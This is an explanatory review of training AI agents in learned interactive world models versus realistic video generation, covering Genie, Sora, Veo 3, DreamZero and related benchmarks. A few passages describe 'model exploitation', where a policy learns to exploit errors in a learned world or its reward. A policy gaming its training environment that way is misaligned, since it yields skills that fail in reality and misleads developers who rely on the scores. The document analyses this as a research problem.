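# Training AI agents in interactive simulated worlds: the argument, its rivals and the evidence

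## Video generators, simulators and interactive world models

An AI agent observes its surroundings and acts on them, and people judge it by the results. Chess programs and table-clearing robots are both agents, and the robot is also an embodied agent because it acts through a body in a space it sees from within. Agents learn a good deal by trial and error, but each trial in the physical world takes time, wears out equipment and may break something, so researchers have long let agents practise in artificial worlds. Programmers used to write all these worlds by hand, as physics engines and games. Neural networks trained on video can now generate them too, frame by frame, changing the scene as a person or a program steers through it.

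Researchers disagree about the fastest route to general, capable agents. Some favour learned worlds that respond to an agent's actions and let it attempt tasks, while others favour increasingly realistic video. Still others favour one of the older alternatives (prediction in abstract representations, hand-coded simulators, or data from real robots). The relevant experiments test whether realism makes a model more useful to an agent, whether agents improve by practising inside a learned world, and whether those improvements carry over to the physical world.

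### The loop between agent and environment

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error, describes an agent's interaction with the world as a loop. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out this loop formally. At each moment the world is in some state. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the action changes the state, and the new state produces a new observation. The agent also collects rewards, numbers that measure progress on the task.

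Suppose a robot hand has to push a cup closer to a person sitting at a table. The cup stands 10 centimetres from the edge. The observation is a camera image, and the action is a push of some strength. The reward is one point if the cup ends up nearer the person and nothing if it lands on the floor.

The agent chooses actions using a policy, which is usually a neural network. The policy takes as input the task g and the history h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, ..., o_t), which contains every observation o and action a so far. It outputs a probability for each possible action, π(a_t | h_t, g), where the vertical bar means "given". Training searches for the policy that earns the highest total reward on average. For a generalist agent, that average is taken over many environments and tasks.

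The history matters because the agent never sees the whole state. The camera shows where the cup stands, but not whether an opaque cup is full or how much friction the tabletop has. Engineers call such a setting partially observable, and the loop's full name is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action). The agent may still infer what it cannot see. If a light tap moves the cup further than expected, the cup is probably empty, and the next push should be gentler.

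### What each system computes

Three kinds of system can produce pictures of the hand pushing the cup, and they compute quite different things.

- A video generator samples a whole clip: p(frames 1 to T | prompt).
- An interactive world model samples one step at a time: p(next frame | past frames, past actions).
- A coded simulator updates an explicit state by written rules: next state = f(state, action). It then draws the frame from the state.

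To sample is to draw one outcome at random from the many that the model rates as possible.

The coded simulator is the easiest to follow because a reader can do its calculations by hand. Suppose a light push sets an empty 300-gram cup sliding at half a metre per second. Friction stops it after a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is the starting speed, μ the friction coefficient (say 0.3) and g the acceleration of gravity. The cup slides about 4 centimetres and stays on the table. A push twice as strong doubles the speed and quadruples the distance to 17 centimetres, so the cup falls off. If the cup is filled until it weighs 600 grams, the strong push sets it sliding at only half a metre per second, and it again stops after 4 centimetres. To see what a harder push would do, a user changes one number and runs the program again.

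Users can also inspect the simulator's state and read out the position of any object at any step. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the abilities that define a proper simulator, along with reproducing the same course of events from the same inputs. Building the simulation takes labour, though, because someone has to model the cup and the table, find the right friction coefficient, and do it all again for the next kitchen.

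A video generator needs none of that work. It has learned from a large amount of footage what cups and hands look like in motion, and it can generate a clip from a one-sentence description. But as Ghaderi explains in *Video World Models*, such models usually generate all the frames of a clip together, with later frames influencing earlier ones. Frame 50 can't be finished before frame 100, so an agent can't change what the hand does partway through.

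A user can try to change what happens in a generated video by changing the prompt, for example from "the hand pushes the cup gently" to "the hand pushes the cup hard". *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using 319 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair shared an opening frame from real driving or robot-arm footage and differed in one physical detail, such as how hard a car brakes. Nine generators made both clips, and an AI judge checked whether the clips differed as physics requires. The judge agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The best generator, Grok Imagine, passed 51.7% of the checks on pairs, while the four open-source models averaged 27.8%.

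HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check on 64.4% of single clips but only 12.2% of pairs. Pairs that differed in force did best, with 40.4% ending in the correct difference. Pairs that differed in an object's mass did worst, at 7.4%, and Cai and colleagues point out that a light cup and a heavy block can look identical in the first frame. So a prompt can be used to test "what if I push harder?", but as of May 2026 the results were unreliable. Better generators would raise these scores, though the prompt would still be written before the clip starts, so a robot that sees the cup sliding too fast could not reach out and stop it.

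An interactive world model generates one frame at a time, using the previous frames and an action to produce the next. Systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 do this fast enough for a person to move around in the generated world. To compare the effects of two pushes, a researcher can run the model twice from the same past frames, with a different push each time.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of prediction in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* Observational prediction, P(future | history), estimates what usually comes next in similar footage. Interventional prediction, P(future | history, do(actions)), estimates what would come next if someone set the actions from outside, regardless of what the person in the footage would have done. An agent needs interventional prediction to compare possible pushes well, but a model that accepts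 actions as input does not necessarily provide it. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes this point formally.

Suppose every recording in a model's training data came from a careful operator who could feel the weight of the cup and pushed hard only when it was full. In those recordings, a hard push always moves the cup 4 centimetres. A model that learned this pattern would also predict 4 centimetres for a hard push on an empty cup, and a robot acting on that prediction would knock the cup off the table. A coded simulator with the right mass and friction does not make this mistake, because its rules also hold for pushes that nobody has recorded.

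According to Wang and colleagues, learned models sample from the patterns in their data, whereas simulators solve for how a scene physically evolves. They also found that a learned model's internal state is rarely available to users. Of the 163 systems they examined, 6 let a user query the objects in the scene or their physical properties while the model runs. With the rest, a user has to measure how far the cup moved in the picture.

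### Visual fidelity and interaction fidelity

Visual fidelity is how realistic and sharp the generated frames look. Interaction fidelity is how correctly a model shows the effects of an action on the world. Suppose a clip shows a hand pushing a cup with perfect reflections on its glaze, but the cup slides 4 centimetres however hard the hand pushes. The clip has high visual fidelity and almost no interaction fidelity. A crudely drawn grey cylinder that falls when it should has low visual fidelity but high interaction fidelity.

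Interaction fidelity can be poor even when the robot moves correctly. In *Point Dynamics as Proxy for Robotic World Models*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish action following, which is whether the robot in the video carries out the commands, from the response of the objects it touches. In one example, a cup rises into the air with the open gripper that has just released it. They trained the same video model several times with different inputs. Replacing a list of numbers describing the action with a drawing of the robot's commanded motion reduced the error in the robot's position by 62%, but the error in the objects' motion by only 13%. Adding a prediction of how points in the scene would move reduced the object error by a further 8.6%.

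That last gain barely changed the standard image scores. PSNR, which compares generated and real frames pixel by pixel, rose by 0.06 decibels from about 27. Most pixels in a frame show the background or the robot, so a misplaced cup affects only a small patch. Models can even rank in opposite orders on visual quality and response to actions. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) compared two models of driving scenes and found that Vista scored better on visual quality, while Epona led on every measure of response to actions. This comparison shows that the orders can differ, but two models are too few to establish how often they do.

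### What a world model can do for an agent

Planning is the most direct use. Before touching the cup, the robot tries several pushes inside the model, discards those that knock the cup onto the floor, and carries out the best of the rest. It then looks again and replans. The model must distinguish the effects of different pushes and stay accurate as far ahead as the plan reaches.

A policy can also be trained inside a world model, without breaking any real cups. The policy makes thousands of pushes in the model, a separate reward model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the policy toward whatever scored well. This use is more demanding than planning a single push, because training pulls the policy toward any error that raises its score. If cups in the model sometimes hang in the air beyond the edge of the table, the policy will learn to push them there. Researchers call this model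 exploitation. Yu and colleagues stress that improving the model's average accuracy may not prevent it, because the policy ends up wherever the model's predictions are too optimistic.

Once a policy is finished, developers need to test it. Doing so on real robots takes hardware and staff, which Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, name as a main reason to test inside a model instead. Developers mostly want to know which of several policies is best, so a model that makes every policy look somewhat too good is still useful if it ranks them correctly. The test has to be closed-loop: the policy acts, sees the frame that the model generates in response, and acts again. In an open-loop test the model predicts onward from real recorded frames, which is easier, and Yu and colleagues report that many models do well there but much worse when they have to build on their own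 output. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore treats testing as a separate problem, and a model that is useful for training policies may still be unreliable for testing them.

Mei and colleagues, like An and colleagues, also count the production of synthetic demonstrations, which are videos of a robot doing a task that a policy can learn to imitate. The agent does not act inside the model, so a video generator with no action input can produce them, as long as somebody can recover the robot's movements from the video.

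### Renderers, simulators and planners

People use the phrase "world model" for nearly everything described so far. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. In reinforcement learning the phrase has a narrow meaning, which Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write as p(next state, next observation, reward | state, action). Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company devoted to world models, keeps close to that meaning, describing an agent that predicts the consequences of its own actions. He also said the term is fast becoming a buzzword, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Yu and colleagues count at least six things that now go by the name, including generators of future video that nobody has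 tested as an aid to decisions. Cai and colleagues call the nine generators they tested "world models", although none of them received any control input other than text.

In June 2026 World Labs, the company of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, published the best-known attempt to classify these systems, *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*. It groups them by which part of the agent's loop they output. A renderer outputs observations, meaning pixels for people to look at, and is judged by visual fidelity. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physics accurate enough for a person or a program to compute with. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs actions. When an agent pushes a cup, a renderer shows the cup, a simulator gives its position after the push, and a planner chooses the push. World Labs ranks simulation as the most consequential, arguing that both pictures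 and good actions follow from a correct account of the state. The company has a stake in that ranking, since its product Marble generates three-dimensional scenes with collision surfaces that a physics engine can use.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the split as useful but criticizes it for classifying outputs rather than the models that produce them. One model may produce pixels, states or actions depending on how a user queries it. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, for instance, can fill all three roles.

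The split also leaves out the distinction that matters most to an agent, which is whether it can act in the scene. World Labs places Genie 3 among the renderers, beside ordinary text-to-video products, because both output pixels. But an agent can practise in Genie 3, which accepts actions as the scene unfolds, while it can only watch the video a text-to-video product makes.

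## The case for training agents in interactive generated worlds

Several groups of researchers argue that agents should practise in worlds like those of Genie 3, but none of them sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their papers and announcements, it has five premises:

1. Agents learn to act by acting and seeing what follows.
2. Acting in the physical world is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous.
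3. The artificial worlds that people build by hand are too few and too narrow.
4. A learned interactive world can supply varied environments without limit.
5. For training agents, correct responses to actions and tasks that an agent can attempt matter more than picture quality.

The conclusion is that generated interactive worlds will speed up progress towards general agents, and will do so more than increasingly realistic video would.

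### Learning from consequences

The best-known case for learning by acting is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning. They argue that AI trained on human writing is nearing a limit, partly because developers have used up most of the data that could improve a strong model, and partly because a model that imitates people also learns their mistakes. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the will of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained it by Newton's laws. People got past each idea by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think agents will have to do the same.

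Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then produced a hundred million more by trial and error, with a program checking each proof. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring at silver level. Language models reached gold level the next year.

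A proof checker is a nearly ideal training environment because it is fast, takes little compute and does not accept wrong proofs. AlphaProof therefore shows how far an agent can get by learning from the consequences of its actions when those consequences are correct. A generated world with errors, such as a kitchen where cups sometimes hang in the air, is a worse training environment, and the AlphaProof result does not show how much worse.

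Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of real experience, with rewards that come from measurable events such as a change in heart rate or an exam result. They do not argue for training in generated worlds, and they expect any fixed method of producing synthetic data to fall behind as the agent improves. They want agents to use world models for planning and to correct those models whenever real outcomes differ from the predictions.

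Sutton and Silver have since founded separate companies. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They hold that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026).

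In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (WIRED, 2026), Silver says he plans to place agents inside simulations. He gives few details, so it is unclear whether people would program these simulations or a learned model would generate them. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of his investors, Huang and Lin, describe an agent that learns without any imitation "in a world built to teach it". Silver and his co-author on the standard defence of learning by acting now disagree about whether an artificial world is a good place to do it.

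### The price of a real trial

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) makes the most detailed argument about cost. Sherry Yang, a computer scientist at New York University, observes that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman agents where trials are cheap, as in Go and competitive programming, but as of February 2026 had not done so for household robots or laboratory science. Yang concludes that the algorithms and network designs are good enough and that the cost of each trial holds agents back. A robot can act no faster than its motors allow, and checking a scientific idea can take months.

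That contrast could also arise because Go and programming contests have exact rules and a clear way to tell success from failure, which a cluttered kitchen lacks. If those differences matter as much as the ease of running trials, making trials easy to run won't be enough to produce a superhuman robot.

Slow trials also hurt in a less obvious way. In a large training run, many copies of an agent gather attempts while a central program updates the policy. If results take hours to arrive, the policy has changed many times since the agent made the attempt. Learning algorithms correct for this by weighting each action by a ratio:

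π_new(a | o, g) / π_old(a | o, g)

The importance ratio is the probability that the current policy gives an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Suppose each update makes a rare action 10% more likely. After 50 updates the ratio is 1.1^50, or about 117, so one old attempt counts as much as 117 fresh ones. If each update makes the action 10% less likely instead, the ratio falls to about 0.005 and the attempt counts for almost nothing. Common algorithms clip the ratio to keep it near one, but the policy learns little when most ratios hit the limit.

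Some trials are quick but risky. An agent learning to use a computer by trial and error in somebody's live account could send real money to the wrong person, so Yang would rather have it practise in a generated copy of the software.

Yang therefore proposes to put a learned model between the agent and the world. The model, W = (T̂, R̂, Ĝ), has three parts, each estimated from real data, as the hats indicate. T̂ predicts what happens after an action, R̂ scores the result, and Ĝ supplies realistic tasks and starting scenes. For the robot with the cup, T̂ can be a video model that takes actions as input, and R̂ a reward model. The agent practises on tasks from Ĝ and occasionally attempts one in the real world. Developers use the result to correct both the agent and the world model, so the next round of practice uses a more accurate model. Sutton described such a loop, Dyna, in 1991. Researchers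 mostly used it for one task at a time, and Yang hopes that a single model of the physical world can serve many tasks.

Yang considers all the alternatives inadequate. Robots that imitate expert demonstrations often fail when a scene differs from the recordings, and the demonstrations are expensive to collect. An agent that learns only from a fixed log of past attempts has to use pessimistic estimates for everything outside the log. Coded simulators differ from reality in appearance and physics.

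Real trials are expensive, and so are the data that teach a model how the world responds to actions. Yang names the shortage of recordings that include actions as a main obstacle to building world models, and suggests that software could infer the actions in ordinary videos and that laboratories could log the experiments they already run. The cost of real trials is a reason to build a learned world only if the model needs fewer trials than the agents trained in it would have needed. A model that serves many agents and tasks is much more likely to meet that condition than a model of one tabletop.

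Silver and Sutton see an advantage in slow real-world tests such as drug trials, because the delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. Agents that could do most of their testing in a generated world would be less limited by these delays.

### Worlds without limit

The complaint that hand-built worlds are too few and too narrow comes mainly from Google DeepMind. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Genie 2* that a shortage of rich and varied environments had long held back the training of general embodied agents. In *Project Genie*, which announced a public prototype, Google contrasts its chess and Go agents with a general AI, which would have to handle the diversity of the real world.

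Silver and Sutton agree that agents trained in simulators stayed narrow, but they blame the kind of problem the simulators posed. Such agents matched or beat people at backgammon, StarCraft II and the racing game Gran Turismo. On Silver and Sutton's account, they did not make the jump to reality because each simulated problem was closed and had one precisely defined reward, whereas real problems are open-ended and have many vague ones. More landscapes would not fix that. A Genie world also comes without a reward. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) point out in *Genie 3* that the model has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions. Something else still has to set the task and score the attempt, and Yang uses Ĝ and R̂ for this.

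The idea of generating environments automatically is older than the Genie models. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and later an adviser to the Genie 2 team, observed that hand-designed parts of AI systems keep giving way to learned ones. In computer vision, researchers first programmed whole systems by hand, then designed only the edge and texture detectors and let the machine learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let it learn everything. Clune expected AI research itself to go the same way. He proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn network architectures and learning methods and generate effective learning environments. As evidence that this could work, he cited Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced the human mind, although it used an enormous amount of computation. He thought generating the environments would be the hardest part and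 noted that researchers had barely begun on it.

Five years later the Genie 2 team had a model that turned a single image into a playable scene, and wrote of a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds". Parker-Holder and Fruchter promised an "unlimited curriculum" and called world models a key stepping stone to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Clune defines roughly as AI at least as smart as humans. *Genie 3*, the abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, repeats the phrase. Google announced a successor, Genie 4, in October 2026, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* again describes an unlimited range of environments as a step towards AGI.

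The number of scenes is unlimited, but an agent can spend only a short time in each one, up to a minute in Genie 2, a few minutes in Genie 3 and around a minute in Genie 4. The range of actions is also narrow. A user of Genie 3 can type a request for rain or a new character, but an agent mostly moves around, and a robot can't learn to push a cup in a world that only lets it walk around the table. In Google DeepMind's robotics example for Genie 4, a language model writes a plan and passes its steps to the simulation as text captions, which are much coarser than physical controls such as the force of a push.

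Someone or something also has to turn a supply of scenes into a curriculum, which in machine learning means a series of tasks that suits what the learner can currently do. The Genie announcements describe testing a finished agent in generated worlds, but not training one there. The agent was SIMA, which follows written instructions in video games. Google DeepMind has since rebuilt it around its Gemini models, as announced in *SIMA 2* (2025). In one Genie 2 scene, researchers told SIMA to open a red door or a blue one. In the Genie 3 worlds, they gave it several goals to reach by navigating.

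Yang's approach is closer to a curriculum, since Ĝ learns from records of what people do. Developers can then vary those tasks. WorldGym, one of the systems Yang describes, uses image-editing software to insert new objects into a picture of a robot's workspace, and pairs the picture with an instruction such as "Pick Taylor Swift". Developers can use tasks that depend only on colour, or only on shape, to find out what a policy is bad at.

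### How much pictures matter

Only premise 5, which ranks correct responses and achievable tasks above picture quality, sets the argument against video generation. Few of its supposed advocates hold it in a strong form. Yang comes nearest, warning that measures of perceptual quality may not reflect how useful a model is for planning. She would judge a world model by how well an agent trained in it performs in the real world without further practice. But she also asks for high-fidelity models. For instance, an agent that practises on a generated computer screen needs high resolution to learn to click in the right place. Yang and her colleagues also trained video models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters on footage of robots and people. The training error kept falling as the models grew, and Yang takes this as a reason to build larger ones.

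The Genie teams have given up some picture quality for speed. The published Genie 2 clips came from a slow version of the model, and the version people could play in real time produced worse pictures. The teams still count realism as progress. Parker-Holder and Fruchter credit Google's video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3 with a deep understanding of intuitive physics. Genie 4 uses another Google model, Gemini Omni, to make its worlds look and behave like real ones, and Google DeepMind writes that practice in "truer-to-life environments" brings agents closer to working in the physical world.

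Nearly everyone who argues for training agents in interactive generated worlds thinks video generation is useful, and many build on it. They disagree with the makers of video generators, and to some extent with one another, about what to improve next. A laboratory can use its next year of computing to make frames sharper, or to make worlds that last longer, allow more actions and contain tasks.

The first four premises do not settle that choice. Even if agents need practice, real practice is expensive, hand-built worlds are scarce and learned worlds are plentiful, picture quality could still be the most important property of a learned world. A robot that has only seen crude drawings of cups may not recognise one through a real camera. A model may also learn how a pushed cup slides and falls by learning to produce realistic video, in which case pictures and responses would improve together.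 To find out which matters more, researchers would have to train agents in worlds that differ in visual fidelity but respond equally well to actions, and then in worlds that look alike but respond differently.

The other premises are also empirical, to different degrees. Almost everyone accepts that agents learn something by acting, but the stronger claim that imitation will never be enough is a forecast. Researchers can measure the cost of a robot trial, which will change as robots get cheaper. Whether hand-built worlds are too narrow depends partly on how many variations programmers can produce automatically.

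The conclusion does not follow from the five premises, because they leave out the requirement that skills learned in the generated world transfer to the real one. Yang acknowledges that transfer could fail because agents may learn to exploit flaws in the model, video models hallucinate, and researchers poorly understand how learned worlds behave when they start from an unfamiliar scene.

### What "faster" could mean

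Advocates promise faster progress in at least three senses. An agent may need fewer real interactions to learn a skill, learning the skill may take less money or time in total, or general ability may arrive sooner.

The simplest test is to train agents on the same skill with and without practice in a learned world, then compare how many real attempts each needs to reach the same success rate. Yang cites work in which robots trained partly in a world model needed far fewer real attempts than robots trained only on hardware. Dreamer 4, an agent that practised Minecraft inside a learned model, provides similar evidence from a game.

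Training in a world model can save robot time and still cost more overall. Suppose a laboratory cuts the number of real cup pushes from 2,000 to 200. At 30 seconds a push, it saves 15 hours of robot time. If it spent a week of computing on a hundred graphics chips to build the world model, it probably lost money on the cup task. The model may still pay off if the laboratory also uses it to teach fifty other skills. Evidence on cost would therefore have to include the price of collecting the data and training the world model and the reward model, spread over everything the models are used for. It would also need a fair comparison, such as a coded simulator or the same money spent on demonstrations.

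When the Genie teams call their work a stepping stone to AGI, they mean that it would bring general ability sooner, which is the hardest claim to test. Clune, who makes the claim most explicitly, thought his route would more likely than not get there before the piecemeal efforts of most researchers, mainly because it could use ever more computing power. He was highly uncertain about this, however, and wanted both routes funded. A saving on cup pushing would be weak evidence for the claim. Better evidence would be an agent that keeps improving at tasks it has never seen, in worlds that nobody generated for it, as the number of generated training worlds grows. The improvement would also have to be larger than the same money could produce if spent on, for example, video or real robots.

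## The case for high-fidelity video generation

Advocates of video generation point to the amount of data it can use. Robots that record both what they see and what they do have produced little footage. NVIDIA's DreamZero project, for example, collected about 500 hours for its main robot. People have filmed vastly more, including most of the tasks a household robot might have to do. Almost none of this footage includes motor commands, but a video generator can learn from it without them.

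Developers train most video generators by adding random noise to clips and having a network recover the originals. To do this well, the network has to represent whatever determines the frames. If a hand pushes a cup behind a teapot, a network that keeps track of the hidden cup will better predict where it will reappear than one that doesn't. Representing the cup's weight, the table's friction and the person's intentions helps in the same way. On this view, realistic video is a sign that the network has learned about objects, motion and causes, so work on realism is also work on the model that an agent needs.

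Actions come last, and the reason they can wait is a rule of probability:

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | video, past)

The first factor describes what is likely to happen next, and a model can learn it from ordinary footage. The second, which engineers call inverse dynamics, describes which motor commands would produce the movement in the video. Learning it requires recordings from robots, but it is a much smaller problem, since anyone who sees an arm move five centimetres to the left can work out roughly which way its motors turned. A laboratory could therefore use most of its computing to train on general video and add data from a particular robot at the end.

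Some advocates of learned worlds accept much of this. Yang (2025), in *Scaling World Models for Agents*, treats any label aligned in time with a video as a kind of action, whether it is a caption, a camera movement, a key press or the displacement of a robot arm. She and her colleagues trained one model on 21 million pairs of videos and labels. The disagreement is over how much a model can learn from video alone and how much it has to learn from actions.

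### Sora and the scaling claim

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) brought the argument to wide attention. It introduced Sora, a model that generated up to a minute of high-definition video from a text prompt, and called scaling such models "a promising path" towards general simulators of the physical world.

The evidence was a set of behaviours that appeared as the model grew. Objects kept their places in three-dimensional space as the camera moved, and people and animals often persisted after being hidden or leaving the frame. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who ate a burger left bite marks. OpenAI had not built geometry or objects into the network, and attributed these abilities to scale alone. It also reported that glass did not shatter properly, food did not always change when eaten, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

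The Sora clips were thin evidence because OpenAI chose them, gave no error rates and withheld the details of the model. The argument also leaves for later the problem of letting an outside agent act in the generated world. When prompted with the word "Minecraft", Sora generated both the game world and the player's moves, but an outside agent could not take over the controls.

Sora's later history is better evidence about OpenAI's budget than about the scaling claim. When the company released a successor in September 2025, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) still described world simulation as critical for training AI that understands the physical world. Six months later the company decided to close the Sora app and developer interface, which used a great deal of scarce computing power. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the research team would continue working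 on world simulation for robotics. The product ended on April 26, 2026, though The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that it may return. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers elsewhere because its general-purpose models had begun to run robots.

### Tasks nobody trained the model for

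If prediction teaches a network how the visual world works, the network should be able to do things nobody trained it to do. Language models are a precedent, since they learned to continue text and turned out to be able to translate and answer questions. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in Google's video generator Veo 3. "Zero-shot" means the model gets an instruction but no training on the task.

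The researchers gave Veo 3 a picture to use as the first frame and an instruction such as "the red circle slides smoothly along the white path", and the model generated an eight-second video. They tried 62 tasks informally, with twelve attempts each, and measured performance on seven tasks more carefully, producing 18,384 videos in all.

Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing the edges of objects, against 0.90 for the best specialised system. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, it produced the right number in up to 93% of cases. It solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid, while Veo 2, released months earlier, solved 14%. It did worse than random guessing on puzzles that required rotating or reflecting a shape.

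These scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that solved them on one attempt in seven would also reach 78%. This scoring suits a program that can check all ten videos and keep a correct one, but a robot has to know which video is right before it moves. The wording of the prompt also mattered a lot, with a gap of 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts on one symmetry test. A language model in Google's system rewrites each prompt, and the researchers suspect that this model, rather than the video generator, solved the Sudoku. However, they found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture.

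The study is least exact on the abilities that matter most for agents. Veo 3 generated plausible clips of burning, floating and falling objects and of hands handling tools, but the researchers judged these clips by eye and left physics out of the seven tasks they measured. They report that Veo 3 failed to generate instructions for folding laundry and to plan how to move a sofa through a small door. They tested no robots, though Google DeepMind has since used a simulator built on Veo to evaluate robot policies.

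### Generating video and motor commands together

The most direct evidence for video generation comes from robots. Until recently, most general robot policies were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network trained on still images and text and learn to output motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), following an argument by the developers of the UniWAM system, explains that the network then learns physics only from the commands in its training. A world action model instead starts from a video generator and predicts future images along with the commands.

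Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built DreamZero this way at NVIDIA, on top of a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It works in short stretches of 1.6 seconds:

1. The system joins the robot's camera images into one picture and compresses it. The network receives this picture, several seconds of earlier images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "fold the shirt".
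2. The system fills the next 1.6 seconds with random numbers. Some of them stand for future video and the rest for 48 successive motor commands.
3. The network estimates how each number should change to give a likely video with matching commands. The system moves all the numbers part of the way and asks the network again, up to 16 times.
4. The robot carries out the commands while the network works on the next stretch.
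5. The system throws away the predicted images and puts the real camera images in their place, so a mistake in the imagined video does not spoil the next prediction.

Training prepares the network for step 3. The developers take a real recording x₁, which contains both video and commands, and random noise x₀, and mix them:

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to output the difference x₁ − x₀, which points from the noise to the recording. Suppose the right value for one motor command is 1.0 and the random starting value is −0.6. The difference is 1.6, so four equal steps take the command through −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to 1.0. Video and commands share the same t during training and go through the same network, so the commands come to fit the movement in the generated video.

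A plain version needed 5.7 seconds of computing for each 1.6 seconds of motion. The team cut the computing time to 0.15 seconds, partly by training a variant that finishes the commands while the video is still mostly noise. With one denoising step, this variant completed 74% of a table-clearing task. The ordinary model completed 52% with one step and 83% with four.

In their main comparison, Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero and two leading VLAs on about 500 hours of robot recordings. People had made these by remotely controlling a two-armed mobile robot in homes, shops, offices and restaurants. The models were then tested in new places with new objects. On ten kinds of task from the training data, DreamZero completed 62.2% of the steps on average. The best VLA completed 27.4%, although its developers had already trained it on thousands of hours of data from other robots. On ten tasks absent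 from the recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero scored 39.5% and the best VLA 16.3%. VLAs without earlier robot training scored near zero on both sets of tasks.

These figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks. With a different robot arm on 20 unfamiliar tasks, DreamZero finished the whole task in 9 of 40 attempts, compared with 5 and 3 for the two VLAs. After further training on shirt folding and table clearing, it did about as well as the VLAs on those tasks.

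Ye and colleagues found that when DreamZero failed, it had usually generated a video of the wrong plan, which the robot then carried out faithfully. On easy tasks, the version with 14 billion parameters scored 50% and the version with 5 billion scored 21%, while vision-language-action models of similar sizes scored zero. From results like these, they conclude that "improving robotic capabilities reduces to improving video generation".

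### Which part of video prediction helps

DreamZero differs from its rivals in both its starting network and its training objective, so the comparison cannot show which made the difference. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison. It trained a robot policy built on a pretrained video generator twice on the same demonstrations, once to predict both video and commands and once to predict only commands. On a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks, success was 91.8% with video prediction and 83.8% without. On a real robot folding towels, the version without video prediction succeeded only 10% of the time. Both versions started from the same video generator, so pretraining on internet video was not enough on this task; the policy also had to keep predicting video while it learned to act. However, π0.5, a VLA with extensive earlier training on robot data,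 folded towels best.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the trained policy could skip the imagined video and output commands directly with almost no loss. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) showed that this holds only for familiar tasks. It compared a policy that predicts the future while it acts with a matched one that does so only in training. The first scored 97.8% on the tasks they had practised and the second 96.9%. When the researchers changed things like the lighting, camera angle or layout, the scores fell to 67.7% and 53.8%.

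Zhou and colleagues next tested the claim that learning actions takes little data by withholding a whole group of tasks from the training on commands. The policy that predicted the future solved 6% of them. After they trained its video half on recordings of those tasks with the commands removed, it solved 70%. The policy that did not predict the future barely improved with the same recordings. On a real robot, an improved design's success rate on an unfamiliar sorting task rose from 2% to 88% after training on videos of the task.

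That is strong support for learning from watching, though the simulated recordings showed the same kind of robot in the same kind of scene. Video of people is closer to what the internet offers. When Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of it to DreamZero's training, progress on nine unfamiliar tasks rose from 38% to 54%, but the standard errors were 8 and 10 points, so the true gain could be small.

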